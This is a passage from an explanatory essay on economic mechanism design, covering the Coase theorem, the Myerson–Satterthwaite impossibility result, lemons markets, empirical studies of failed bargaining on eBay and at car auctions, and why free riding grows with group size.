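# Why coordination stays hard as capability rises: private information, delegation and politics

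## What is a coordination mechanism, and what could limit it?

A coordination mechanism is any set of rules that turns the choices or reports of several parties into a joint outcome. Examples include contracts, markets, votes, regulations and treaties. Economists study such rules because people, firms and states often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Better rules would prevent some of these failures, but others would occur under any rules. The formal theory began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, Hurwicz in 1960 described a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages.

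### A factory and its neighbours

In an invented example, smoke from a factory drifts over a laundry, a school and a market garden. It costs the laundry $40,000 a year and the school and the garden $30,000 each, for a total of $100,000. A filter that stops the smoke would cost the factory $90,000 a year. The filter would save $10,000 a year more than it costs, so fitting it is the "first best", meaning the best outcome if everything were known and enforceable.

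To reach that outcome, the four parties have to find one another, negotiate, write terms, monitor the filter and enforce the deal. The costs of these steps are called transaction costs, and if they came to more than $10,000 a year, the deal would not be worth making.

Other losses come from strategic behaviour and can occur even when talking costs nothing. Only the laundry knows what the smoke does to its sheets, and only the factory knows what its filter costs. Facts like these, which others cannot observe, are called private information. The school may free ride, offering nothing in the hope that the other two will pay for cleaner air that it will breathe anyway. If the deal needs all three signatures, the garden may hold out, refusing to sign until it gets most of the $10,000.

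A deal can also fail after it is signed. The factory may take the money and switch the filter off at night. The neighbours face moral hazard if they cannot see what the factory does, because its interests differ from theirs. The usual remedy is verification, meaning checks by others that a party has kept to the agreement. But checks do little if no court will act on the results. If the neighbours foresee that the factory would gain by breaking the deal and that nothing would stop it, they will not pay in the first place. Economists call this a commitment problem.

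### The prisoner's dilemma and the choice of a convention

A second factory now opens across the valley, and each factory's smoke spoils the other's goods. Each owner decides separately whether to run a filter (cooperate) or leave it off (defect). The table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units, with the first factory's payoff first.

| | Second factory cooperates | Second factory defects |
|---|---|---|
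| **First factory cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First factory defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. If the second owner runs the filter, the first gets 3 by running it too and 5 (the temptation) by defecting. If the second owner defects, the first gets 0 (the sucker's payoff) by running the filter and 1 by defecting. The first owner does better by defecting in both cases. The second owner has the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had run the filter.

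The owners can understand the problem, meet, agree that 3 is better than 1 and shake hands, and each will still do better by leaving the filter off. Different payoffs could change this. If a court fined every defector 3 units, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator would fall from 5 to 2, and the payoff for defecting against a defector from 1 to −2. Each owner would then run the filter whatever the other did.

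Choosing a convention is a much easier problem. Two lorry drivers who meet on the valley road need to keep to the same side, and neither cares which. If one signals "left", the other has every reason to go left too, and the first has no reason to lie. People can still settle on a bad convention. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of voters who all believe that a certain candidate cannot win, so they avoid wasting their votes on that candidate and the belief comes true. Better communication could help those voters, but it won't help the two factory owners unless it also changes what they gain by defecting.

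### Coase's benchmark

Most economists before 1960 followed Arthur Pigou and would have made a factory liable for the damage from its smoke, taxed it or excluded it from the district. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) objected that the harm is reciprocal. The smoke harms the neighbours, but stopping it harms the factory, and the question is which harm is more serious.

Coase's worked example concerns a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. The crop sells at $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer costs $3 in lost crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he pays the farmer an extra $3 for keeping the third steer. If it does not, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to give the steer up, and forgoing that money is as much a cost to him as paying it. Under either rule, he keeps the third steer only if it earns more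 than $3 above his other costs.

The same goes for the factory. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the factory fits a $90,000 filter to avoid paying $100,000 in damages. If the factory has a right to smoke, the neighbours pay it between $90,000 and $100,000 to fit the filter. The law determines who pays, but the air is clean in both cases.

George Stigler named this result the Coase theorem in a 1966 textbook. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, separates two claims in it. The efficiency claim is that the parties will reach the arrangement with the greatest total value, and the invariance claim is that they will reach the same arrangement whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase explicitly assumed that the parties sell their goods in competitive markets, that the law defines at the outset who holds which right, and that the pricing system works without cost.

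Coase called the last assumption "very unrealistic" in the article itself, and listed what a transaction requires: finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up the contract and inspecting for compliance. Once these things cost money, some worthwhile deals do not happen and the initial assignment of rights matters a great deal. A single firm could instead own all the affected land, a government could regulate the smoke, or everyone could put up with it. Each of these has costs too, and Coase wanted economists to compare them case by case. He thought regulation was especially likely to help where smoke affects many people. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), Coase called the theorem a "stepping stone" to the study of economies with positive transaction costs. It irritated him that people described a world without transaction costs as "Coasian". In a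 1988 passage reproduced in Pollock's *Coase on Being Misunderstood*, he wrote that this was the world of modern economic theory, and that he had hoped to persuade economists to leave it.

Whether the theorem is true, even as a benchmark, depends on what "transaction costs" covers. If the term covers only the costs of meeting, haggling, drafting and policing, Medema finds the theorem plainly invalid, because parties can still bluff and free-ride when talking is free. If it also covers all information costs, so that zero transaction costs means everyone knows everything about everyone else, he accepts the theorem as sound, provided the parties are rational. (Invariance needs further assumptions about their preferences and wealth.) But no policy question arises in such a world. The narrow meaning is more useful here because it separates the cost of talking from the losses that strategic behaviour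 causes.

Economists have disagreed about how large those losses are. Coase regarded strategic behaviour as unimportant and expected people to settle on a reasonable division of the gains. The legal economist Robert Cooter thought it was an almost insurmountable obstacle, and contrasted the Coase theorem with a "Hobbes theorem", under which the parties never agree on how to divide the gains.

### What a good mechanism has to achieve

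In a version of the earlier example where the factory has the right to emit smoke, the three neighbours want to buy the filter together. Each knows only its own damage, so they ask a mediator to collect reports. Each neighbour has a reason to understate its damage if its bill rises with its report, and would have a reason to exaggerate if the mediator were paying out compensation instead. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if each party does best by reporting truthfully, or by acting as the mechanism intends. The strong version requires honesty to be the best choice whatever the others report, while the weaker version requires only that it be best on average for a party that expects the others to be honest.

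Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a rule of the strong kind in the early 1970s. The mediator buys the filter only if the reports add up to more than $90,000, and charges each neighbour $90,000 minus the sum of what the others reported. If everyone reports honestly, the laundry pays $30,000 and the school and the garden pay $20,000 each. A neighbour's report affects whether the mediator buys the filter, but not the size of that neighbour's bill. If the school reports $15,000 instead of its true $30,000, the total drops to $85,000, the mediator doesn't buy the filter, and the school misses out on a net gain of $10,000. If the school exaggerates, it may have to pay more than the filter is worth to it.

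The bills come to $70,000 and the filter costs $90,000, so someone outside has to supply the difference. The rule therefore fails budget balance, the requirement that payments among the parties need no outside subsidy. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet solved that problem in 1979 by settling for the weaker version of honesty. But their mechanism can violate voluntary participation, which economists also call individual rationality. This requires that no party that knows its own valuation expect to lose by joining. A private mediator, unlike a government, cannot compel the neighbours to take part.

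When the first best is out of reach, the sensible standard is the second best, the best outcome the parties can reach given the incentive constraints. Reaching it usually involves paying somebody for what they know. Suppose the filter costs the factory either $90,000 or $70,000, and only the factory knows which. If the neighbours offer $90,000, the factory will certainly accept, but a low-cost factory will gain $20,000 just because only it knows its costs. This gain is called an information rent. If the neighbours offer $75,000 instead, a high-cost factory will refuse, and a filter worth $100,000 will not be fitted.

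### The revelation principle

Parties can bargain in endless ways, such as making sealed offers, haggling for a month or hiring brokers. The revelation principle makes it manageable to show that none of these procedures could reach the first best, without examining each one. Under this principle, any equilibrium of any bargaining game can be copied by a mechanism in which the parties honestly report what they know. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

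In some haggling game, a factory whose true cost is $70,000 does best by claiming $85,000. To copy this game, a mediator asks the factory for its true cost in confidence and promises to play the factory's own strategy on its behalf. On hearing $70,000, the mediator claims $85,000. If the factory lied, the mediator would play the strategy of a factory with a different cost. The factory could have played that strategy in the original game and preferred not to. As Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) put it in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, a party with a reason to lie to the mediator would have had a reason to lie to itself. The outcome is the same as before, including the lost deals, because the mediator now does the factory's bluffing.

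A limit proved for honest-report mechanisms therefore holds for every bargaining procedure, no matter how many rounds it has or how well the parties play. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this result, the revelation principle, to prove that a buyer and a seller who are unsure of each other's valuations cannot, in general, realise every gain from trade without an outside subsidy.

The construction assumes a mediator who keeps to the rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that the honest equilibrium may not be the only one, and that the parties may end up in a worse one. Neither point weakens the principle as a way of proving limits, since both mean that real bargaining may do worse than the honest-report mechanism. The assumption that the parties play an equilibrium matters more, because people who tell the truth when lying would benefit them can exceed the limits in the theorems.

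### Three kinds of obstacle

The obstacles so far fall into three kinds: the time and effort of thinking and communicating, conflicting incentives, and lack of enforcement. Theorists took them up at different times. Much of the early work after 1960 was about how much communication and computation a mechanism needs, and left incentives aside. Hurwicz added incentives in a 1972 paper.

Greater capability reduces the time and effort needed to think and communicate. A party that can find its counterparts at once, work out what a proposal is worth to it and draft the contract in seconds will complete deals that are now too much trouble. Krier expects AI agents to do this for ordinary people in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

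The effect on incentives is harder to predict. A cleverer laundry owner does not necessarily become more willing to reveal her true damage, and may exaggerate it more effectively. A cleverer factory owner may be able to estimate the damage without asking her. Parties who can communicate easily can make threats as well as offers, and Medema notes that costless communication may therefore make agreement less likely. Capability could also help one party hide a breach as well as help another find it, and finding a breach is of little use if nobody can impose the fine. The three kinds also overlap somewhat, since easier inspection lowers a transaction cost and also leaves a party with less to hide.

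Private information makes coordination harder because a party can gain by misreporting what only it knows. The others must then pay it an information rent or lose some worthwhile deals. Delegation adds another set of interests. A principal (the party that delegates a task, such as the neighbours) has to rely on an agent (the party that carries it out, such as the inspector they hire), who may prefer an easy life or a favour from the factory. Politics adds the problem that the parties bound by the rules also help to write them. Public choice, the study of politics that assumes voters, politicians, officials and lobbies pursue their own ends, examines this problem. One possible result is regulatory capture, the steering of regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry.

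## Why can two parties fail to make a deal that would benefit both?

Private information can stop a sale even when everyone knows the sale would benefit both sides. The economist George Akerlof gave the classic example in his 1970 article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (a lemon is a bad car). Each owner knows how good their own car is, but buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one.

Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should be sold. The average car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $7,500 to a buyer, so buyers who can't tell the cars apart will pay up to $7,500. But at that price, owners who value their cars at more than $7,500 keep them. The cars still for sale are worth an average of $3,750 to their owners and $5,625 to buyers. Buyers who realise this will pay no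 more than $5,625, so the owners of the next-best cars withdraw them too, and so on. No cars are sold in the end, because at any price the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three-quarters of that price to a buyer.

The market would survive if each car were worth at least twice as much to a buyer as to its owner, or if buyers could learn the quality of each car, for example by paying a mechanic to inspect it. Sellers of good cars could help by offering warranties, which would cost sellers of bad cars more.

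In Akerlof's market, the seller knows something about what the car is worth to the buyer. Deals can also fail when both sides can inspect the goods as closely as they like and each hides only how much they want the goods.

### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 covers this second case. It rests on the following assumptions:

- One seller owns a single indivisible object, and there is one possible buyer.
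- Each party knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent, so a party's own value gives no clue to the other's.
- Each value can fall anywhere within a range that both parties know, with no gaps. The two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money terms.
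- The parties play an equilibrium of whatever bargaining game they are in.
- Participation is voluntary.
- The budget balances.

Under these assumptions, no mechanism can ensure that a sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only then. The participation requirement is lenient, since it allows a party to regret the deal afterwards as long as that party did not expect to lose on average when the bargaining began.

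### Why the rents exceed the gains

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example of how such a deal can fail, a woman owns a piano that a man might buy. The piano's value to each of them is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. A mediator wants the sale to happen whenever the man values the piano more than the woman does.

A seller who values the piano at 0.3 could claim that her value is 0.4. She would sell less often, but each sale would bring a payment meant for someone who values the piano 0.1 more than she does. To keep her honest, the mediator has to let her gain at least as much from telling the truth as she would from lying. A seller with a value of 0.4 could claim 0.5 in the same way, so these rents build up from the highest value down.

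Each small step is worth its length multiplied by the chance that the imitated seller makes a sale. A seller with value *t* sells whenever the buyer's value is above *t*, which happens with probability 1 − *t*. Adding up the steps from *v* to 1 gives an information rent of (1 − *v*)²/2 for a seller with value *v*, which averages 1/6 over all possible sellers. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, who would like to pass as someone less keen. A buyer with value *v* needs a rent of *v*²/2, which also averages 1/6.

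So the two rents add up to 1/3 on average. The buyer has the higher value only half the time, and in those cases his value exceeds the seller's by 1/3 on average, so the expected gain from trade is 1/6. An outsider would have to cover the 1/6 shortfall.

A version of the Clarke–Groves rule has exactly this shortfall. The buyer pays the value that the seller reports, and the seller receives the value that the buyer reports. If the seller values the item at $300 and the buyer values it at $700, the buyer pays $300 and the seller receives $700. Neither can improve their own price by lying, so both report honestly. But each gains $400 from a sale that creates only $400 in total, so the mediator must supply the other $400.

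Myerson and Satterthwaite also derived the smallest sufficient subsidy for other distributions. Their formula multiplies the probability that the seller's value is below an amount *t* by the probability that the buyer's value is above *t*, then integrates the product from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. In the piano example the product is *t*(1 − *t*), which integrates to 1/6. The integral is always positive if the ranges overlap, so the theorem holds for every such distribution.

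### The best the parties can do

Without a subsidy, some worthwhile sales must be given up, and the second best gives up the least valuable ones. Allowing a sale between a seller with value *s* and a buyer with value *b* creates a gain of *b* − *s*. It also increases the rent of every seller with a value below *s* (a fraction *s* of possible sellers), because they could all imitate this seller. Similarly, it increases the rent of every buyer with a value above *b* (a fraction 1 − *b* of possible buyers). The sale therefore adds rents of 1 − (*b* − *s*). A sale with a gain of 0.9 adds rents of 0.1, while one with a gain of 0.1 adds rents of 0.9.

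Gains must cover rents on average, so the average gain per sale must be at least 1/2. If every worthwhile sale went ahead, the average would be only 1/3. Ruling out sales with a gain below *g* raises the average to (1 + 2*g*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *g* is 1/4. The best feasible mechanism therefore produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, or $250.

| Who sets the rule | Smallest gain at which a sale happens | Probability of a sale | Expected gains from trade | Outside money |
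|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator with a subsidy (first best) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 paid in |
| Mediator without a subsidy (second best) | 1/4 | 9/32 | 9/64 | none |
| Broker who maximises profit | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/24 taken out |

Under the second best, the parties miss about 44% of the worthwhile sales but lose only about 16% of the gains, because the missed sales are the least valuable. The bottom row is for parties who have to trade through a broker. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the broker makes the most money by allowing even fewer sales. In this example, that loses half of the possible gains from trade.

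A very simple game can reach the second best. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied one in which the buyer and the seller each write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise the seller keeps the piano. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her value plus $250, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus $83.

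A seller who values the piano at $300 therefore asks for $450. A buyer who values it at $600 offers $483, and they trade at about $467. A buyer who values it at $500 offers only $417, so there is no sale, even though one would have created a gain of $200. The seller could have prevented this by asking for her true value of $300, but that would have lowered her expected profit from about $101 to about $76.

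With these strategies, a sale happens exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by $250 or more, so no equilibrium of any other voluntary, unsubsidised game has higher expected gains. But the same game has much worse equilibria. In one, the seller always asks for $1,000 and the buyer always offers $0. They never trade, and neither can gain by changing only their own price.

### Ways round the theorem

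Each way around the theorem drops one of its assumptions. In the simplest case, the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values do not overlap. If everyone knows that the piano is worth at most $400 to the seller and at least $600 to the buyer, they can trade at $500 every time. They still have private information, but both know that a sale is worthwhile. Gaps within the ranges can help too. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile sale and no others. The fixed price stops working this way once every value in between has even a small chance of occurring.

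A subsidy gives up budget balance, and in the piano example it has to be as large as the entire expected gain from trade. The buyer and the seller receive the money, so it is not wasted, but an outsider needs a reason to pay it. The parties could raise the money themselves if they signed up before learning their values. Each would expect a rent of $167 and could pay an entry fee of $83 in advance. This drops the assumption that the parties know their values when they decide whether to take part. Advance fees would not work for most sales, because people usually know roughly what they want before they look for someone to trade with.

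#### Shared ownership

In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer dropped the assumption that one party owns the whole object. They showed that partners with equal shares and similar prospects can dissolve a partnership efficiently, without a subsidy and with every partner willing to take part.

Suppose the two people in the piano example each own half of it. Both report their values, and whoever reports the higher value gets the piano and pays the other a third of that value. If the values are $900 and $480, the first partner pays $300 and ends up with a net $600, compared with $450 for the original half share. The second partner gets $300 for a half share worth $240. Some partners will end up worse off, but whatever their own value, each partner gains at least $42 on average. A partner who expects the other to report honestly does best by reporting honestly too.

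It works because neither partner knows in advance whether they will be buying or selling. A seller is tempted to exaggerate the piano's value and a buyer to understate it, but for a partner who could be either, these temptations largely offset each other. In this example, the rents are affordable even with unequal shares, as long as the smaller share is at least about 21%. Below that, it is too predictable which partner will buy and which will sell.

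Shared ownership is also relevant to the Coase theorem, which holds that parties who can bargain freely will reach the best outcome however rights are first assigned. When the parties have private information, the initial assignment of rights can determine whether that outcome is possible at all, even if negotiating takes no money or effort.

#### Several assets at once

Most negotiations between firms or governments cover more than one item. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) studied when two parties can trade two different assets efficiently if participation is voluntary and the budget must balance. They found that it depends on who owns the assets at the start and on whether the assets are complements (worth more together than the sum of their separate values) or substitutes (worth less than that sum).

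| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one asset |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | impossible | possible |
| **Substitutes** | possible | impossible |

"Possible" here means possible for some distributions of values, while "impossible" means impossible for all of them.

Suppose two firms hold one patent each. Either patent alone is worth at most $1 million to its holder, but a product that uses both is worth more than $2 million to either firm. The firms then know that one of them should own both patents, but not which one. The gain from combining the patents is large enough to pay the rents. If one firm already owns both, there is no such assured gain. The firms are then bargaining over a single bundle, so the original theorem applies.

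The result for substitutes with a single owner is more surprising but applies more narrowly. It requires that holding both assets can be a burden, as it might be with two regulatory licences that each carry compliance duties. An owner who would be better off with just one licence gives up little by selling the other, so it takes less money to persuade them to take part. Figueroa and Skreta note that the result would not hold if the owner could discard the unwanted asset at no cost.

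They also studied two identical assets, where each party's private information can be expressed as a single number. Efficient trade is impossible if one party owns both assets and it is uncertain whether trade is worthwhile. If each party owns one, efficient trade is sometimes possible, even if the assets are substitutes. Bundling issues therefore does not reliably make agreement easier.

#### Many buyers and sellers

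The theorem also concerns a single buyer and a single seller, and the loss shrinks quickly as more of each join the market. Suppose ten people own identical pianos. One owner values theirs at $50, the next at $150, and so on up to $950, and ten possible buyers have the same ten values. The total gain is largest if the five buyers with the highest values buy from the five owners with the lowest. The gains on these sales are $900, $700, $500, $300 and $100, for a total of $2,500.

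An organiser who does not know the values can use a rule like one the economist Preston McAfee described in 1992. The organiser asks everyone for their value, identifies the five worthwhile sales and cancels the least valuable one, between a buyer at $550 and a seller at $450. The other four buyers each pay $550, and the other four sellers each receive $450. None of these eight can get a better price by lying, because the values reported by the cancelled pair set the prices. The rule needs no subsidy and leaves the organiser with $400, but it gives up $100 of the $2,500 total gain, or 4%.

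With a hundred people on each side and values spaced $10 apart, the cancelled sale is worth only $10 of the $25,000 in total gains, or 0.04%. With ten times as many traders on each side, the lost share is a hundredth as large. Aldo Rustichini, Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams proved in 1994 that when many traders play the split-the-difference game, the share of gains lost also falls at least as fast as one over the square of the number of traders on each side. In a large market, a trader who bluffs has little effect on the price and risks losing the deal to someone else. This result applies to goods that each person buys separately. When a single decision needs everyone's consent, adding people tends to increase the share of gains lost.

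### How often worthwhile deals fail in practice

A negotiation may fail simply because the buyer values the goods less than the seller does. To count the negotiations that failed even though a deal would have benefited both, researchers have to estimate how much each side valued the goods, because neither side reveals it.

Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, studied about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies. Each seller set a secret reserve price before the auction. If the bidding ended below it, the highest bidder could negotiate with the seller, usually through phone calls from the auction house.

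Larsen used the auction to estimate the hidden values. He inferred the range of buyers' values from the bidding, after allowing for differences between the cars. The highest bid was then the first offer in the negotiation. A seller who accepts $6,000 must value the car at $6,000 or less, and one who walks away must value it at $6,000 or more. Larsen's results are ranges because these responses give only limits on the sellers' values.

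About 35% of the negotiations failed. In 17–24% of all negotiations, the two sides failed to agree even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did, so about half or more of the failures were missed opportunities for a deal that would have benefited both. These missed deals would have provided 17–23% of the available gains for cars sold by dealers and 12–20% for cars sold by institutions.

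Little of this loss comes from the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. For dealers' cars, the best feasible mechanism would fall short of the first best by $9–59 per negotiation, while the actual bargaining fell short by $422–1,139. The unavoidable loss is small because most sellers valued their cars well below what the buyer would pay, and a sale was worthwhile in 82–87% of negotiations. Larsen concludes that the uniform example, with its wide overlap, may be a poor guide to the size of the loss in real markets.

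Larsen offers several explanations for the rest of the loss. The dealers may have settled into one of the worse equilibria, or haggling by alternating offers may be wasteful whichever equilibrium they play. The theoretically best mechanism may also be impractical, because its designer has to know how buyers' and sellers' values are distributed and the parties have to understand why honesty is in their interest. Larsen points out that all of these obstacles stem from private information and that many might disappear if both sides knew everything.

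One of his estimates suggests that a simpler procedure, in which the seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, could recover most of the loss and bring the total gains close to those of the best feasible mechanism. However, buyers would get less than they do from haggling, and the seller would have to be able to refuse to negotiate further.

These estimates assume that dealers value the same car differently for reasons of their own, such as local demand and stock. If sellers also knew about hidden defects, Akerlof's problem would arise as well. Larsen thinks this effect is small in these auctions because the auction houses require sellers to disclose information about the cars and the sellers had not driven them. The auction also reduced the loss by selecting a buyer who valued the car highly. In a simulation where the seller bargained with a randomly chosen buyer instead, the loss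 rose to 39–45% of the available gains.

In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2018) assembled data on over 25 million eBay listings in which a buyer offered less than the listed price. Each side could make up to three offers, and each offer expired after 48 hours. According to the published version, a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Most of the others ended in disagreement or a delayed agreement, which is hard to explain if both sides know each other's values.

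Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, used part of the same data to estimate how many failed deals would have benefited both sides. Their sample has 12,012 negotiations over 36 products. For one popular mobile phone, the two sides agreed in 27.6% of negotiations, but the buyer valued the phone more than the seller did in at least 50.8%. At least 46% of the worthwhile deals therefore failed. This minimum was 37% for the median product and ranged from 18% to 54% across products. Larsen's results for dealers' cars work out at 21–26% on the same basis.

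The eBay figures are minimums, but they depend on assumptions about how people bargain. When Freyberger and Larsen assumed only that people accept and reject offers rationally, the data were consistent with every worthwhile deal going through. Their strongest assumptions sometimes produced contradictory results. The figures above come from assumptions of intermediate strength, for example that sellers who value an item more tend to ask for higher prices.

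Real bargainers do not always behave like the parties in the theorem. Backus and colleagues found that people often propose the midpoint between the last two offers. The other side is more likely to accept the midpoint than some offers that would leave it with more money, which suggests that people care about fairness as well as profit. Larsen cites laboratory experiments in which people who could talk to each other realised more of the gains than is theoretically possible for self-interested players.

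Communication also seems to help outside the laboratory. In May 2016, eBay's German site began letting users attach messages to their offers on desktop but not in its mobile app. Backus, Blake and colleagues compared the two in *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown* and estimated that messaging reduced the rate of failed negotiations by 14% among people who used it because of the change. The benefit grew over time as regular users learned what to write.

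Backus and colleagues found that experienced buyers on eBay get lower prices and experienced sellers get higher ones. But Freyberger and Larsen's minimum estimate of how many worthwhile deals fail was higher when the buyer had more experience or the seller had more reviews. This is only a correlation, and a higher minimum does not prove a higher failure rate. Still, it is what one would expect if practice mainly teaches people to hold out for a better price.

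## Why does agreement get harder as more parties must consent?

When a whole town has to decide whether to clean its air, it makes a single decision and everyone breathes the result, so households don't face the competition that discourages bluffing in a large market. Each extra household also gives the others more reason to leave the cost to someone else.

### Free riding and the size of the group

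The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose every $1 spent on cleaner air brings a town $5 of benefits, spread equally among its households. In a town of four households, a household that spends $1 gets $1.25 back, so it will spend the money without any agreement. In a town of 1,000, it gets back half a cent. Everyone would gain if every household spent $1, but each household does even better if the other 999 pay and it doesn't.

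Olson concluded that small groups can often provide for themselves, especially if one member has a large enough stake to pay alone. Large groups usually need compulsion, or some private reward that only contributors receive, such as the insurance that a trade union offers its members. (Small industries have the same advantage when they lobby.)

The households could sign a contract under which each pays only if the others do. Olson and the economist Avinash Dixit later considered this solution in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997). They argued that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people must first decide whether to attend the negotiation.

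Suppose ten neighbours would each gain $10,000 from a filter that costs $45,000, and all of them know this. Those who come to a meeting bargain efficiently and split the cost equally. If five come, they buy the filter for $9,000 each and end up $1,000 better off, while the five who stay at home gain $10,000 each. A sixth neighbour who came would pay $7,500 for a filter that the other five would have bought anyway.

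Everyone would therefore like to be one of the five who stay home. If the neighbours have no way to settle who attends, each may leave it to chance. In the equilibrium where each of the ten neighbours attends with the same probability, that probability is about 11%, and five or more turn up only about once in 400 meetings.

In Dixit and Olson's model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient outcome. The filter example suggests one reason. If a larger project needs 500 people to attend, each of them gains less than $20 by coming, because otherwise 499 people could have afforded the project. A wasted evening could easily cost them more than that. Dixit and Olson concluded that some coercion may be needed to restore efficiency.

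In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen modelled negotiations over contracts and found that two parties reach an efficient outcome whether or not participation is compulsory. With three or more parties and voluntary participation, some may stay out of the contract on purpose, and the group then provides too little of the public good. In the laboratory, the effect seems real but weaker than in theory. Groups in the experiment in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* fell short of full efficiency, but by less than Dixit and Olson had predicted, particularly when the groups were larger.

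### When only you know what you would pay

The ten neighbours knew what the filter was worth to one another. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement but where people lack this knowledge, because each person's value is private and gives no clue to anyone else's. They proved that, under very mild conditions, the probability that the group goes ahead with a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows.

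Suppose cleaning a town's air costs $400 per household. Each household is equally likely to value clean air at any amount from $0 to $1,000, so the average value is $500. In a town of 10,000 households, the total value is almost certain to be close to $5 million and the cost is $4 million, so everyone can be confident that the project is worthwhile.

A mediator asks each household how much clean air is worth to it and promises to go ahead if the total exceeds the cost. One household can change the total by at most $1,000, which matters only if the total is within $1,000 of $4 million, so in practice a household gets clean air whatever it reports. If reporting $900 led to a higher bill than reporting $0, nobody would report $900. The mediator therefore has to send everyone roughly the same bill. Since a household that puts no value on clean air will refuse to pay anything, the mediator collects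 nothing and the town does not clean its air.

The mediator could make each report matter more by threatening to cancel the project unless the total is unusually high. The rents from the piano example show how much this threat can achieve. With values in thousands of dollars, going ahead when a household has value *v* creates a benefit of *v*. It also adds to the rent of every household with a higher value (a fraction 1 − *v* of possible households), because they could all claim to have value *v*. The most the mediator can collect after rents is therefore *v* − (1 − *v*), or 2*v* − 1.

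This amount has to average at least 0.4 to cover the cost, so the average value has to be at least 0.7, or $700, in the cases where the project goes ahead. Two households quite often have an average that high, but in a large town the average is almost always close to $500.

| Number of households | Probability that the project is worthwhile | Highest possible probability that it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
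| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | less than one in a billion |

As the group grows, the project becomes less likely to happen, even though it is more certain to be worthwhile. A buyer and a seller who both know that a sale is worthwhile can agree on a price, but such knowledge may not be enough for a large group. Mailath and Postlewaite give an example in which everyone knows that going ahead is efficient, yet the probability of going ahead approaches zero as the group grows.

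In 1989, the economist Rafael Rob published a companion result about a polluting plant that has to compensate its neighbours. Residents are tempted to exaggerate their harm because one person's claim barely affects whether the plant opens. Everyone therefore claims as much as the worst-affected resident, and the plant cannot afford to pay them all.

The pessimistic result applies to projects whose total cost grows with the group, so that each member must contribute substantially however many members there are. Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, notes that if the total cost stays fixed while the number of beneficiaries rises, the required contribution per person shrinks faster than each person's influence on the decision. A very large group can then come close to the first-best outcome.

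### The status quo or coercion

A town council could avoid the problem and get the project done by charging every household $400. But the 40% of households that value clean air at less than $400 would lose, and some of them would have refused if they could. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, showed that large groups face this choice between compulsion and failing to act much more generally.

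The result applies to any change that benefits some people and hurts others. Neighbours' values can be closely related, as long as the values of people far apart in the group are almost independent. Bargaining must be anonymous, meaning that the outcome can depend on how many people report each value but not on who reports it. Decisions must also settle down as the group grows. Under these conditions, the outcome becomes almost constant, whatever people's values are. Either almost nothing changes, or the change goes ahead at the expense of people who would have vetoed it.

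Lehrer and Neeman defend anonymity on the practical ground that a mechanism that tracked how each person relates to every other would be very complex. But they accept that some readers will take the result as a limit on anonymous mechanisms only.

If a government can compel people to take part, a large population can make it easier to decide whether to fund a public project. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studied a case where the average value people place on the project is unknown, so nobody can tell in advance whether it is worthwhile. If everyone must pay an equal share, a person in a very large group cannot change the decision or their own bill by lying. The government can then find out whether to go ahead by asking people how much they value the project. Hellwig warns that groups who coordinate their answers might still distort the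 result.

### Using what neighbours know about each other

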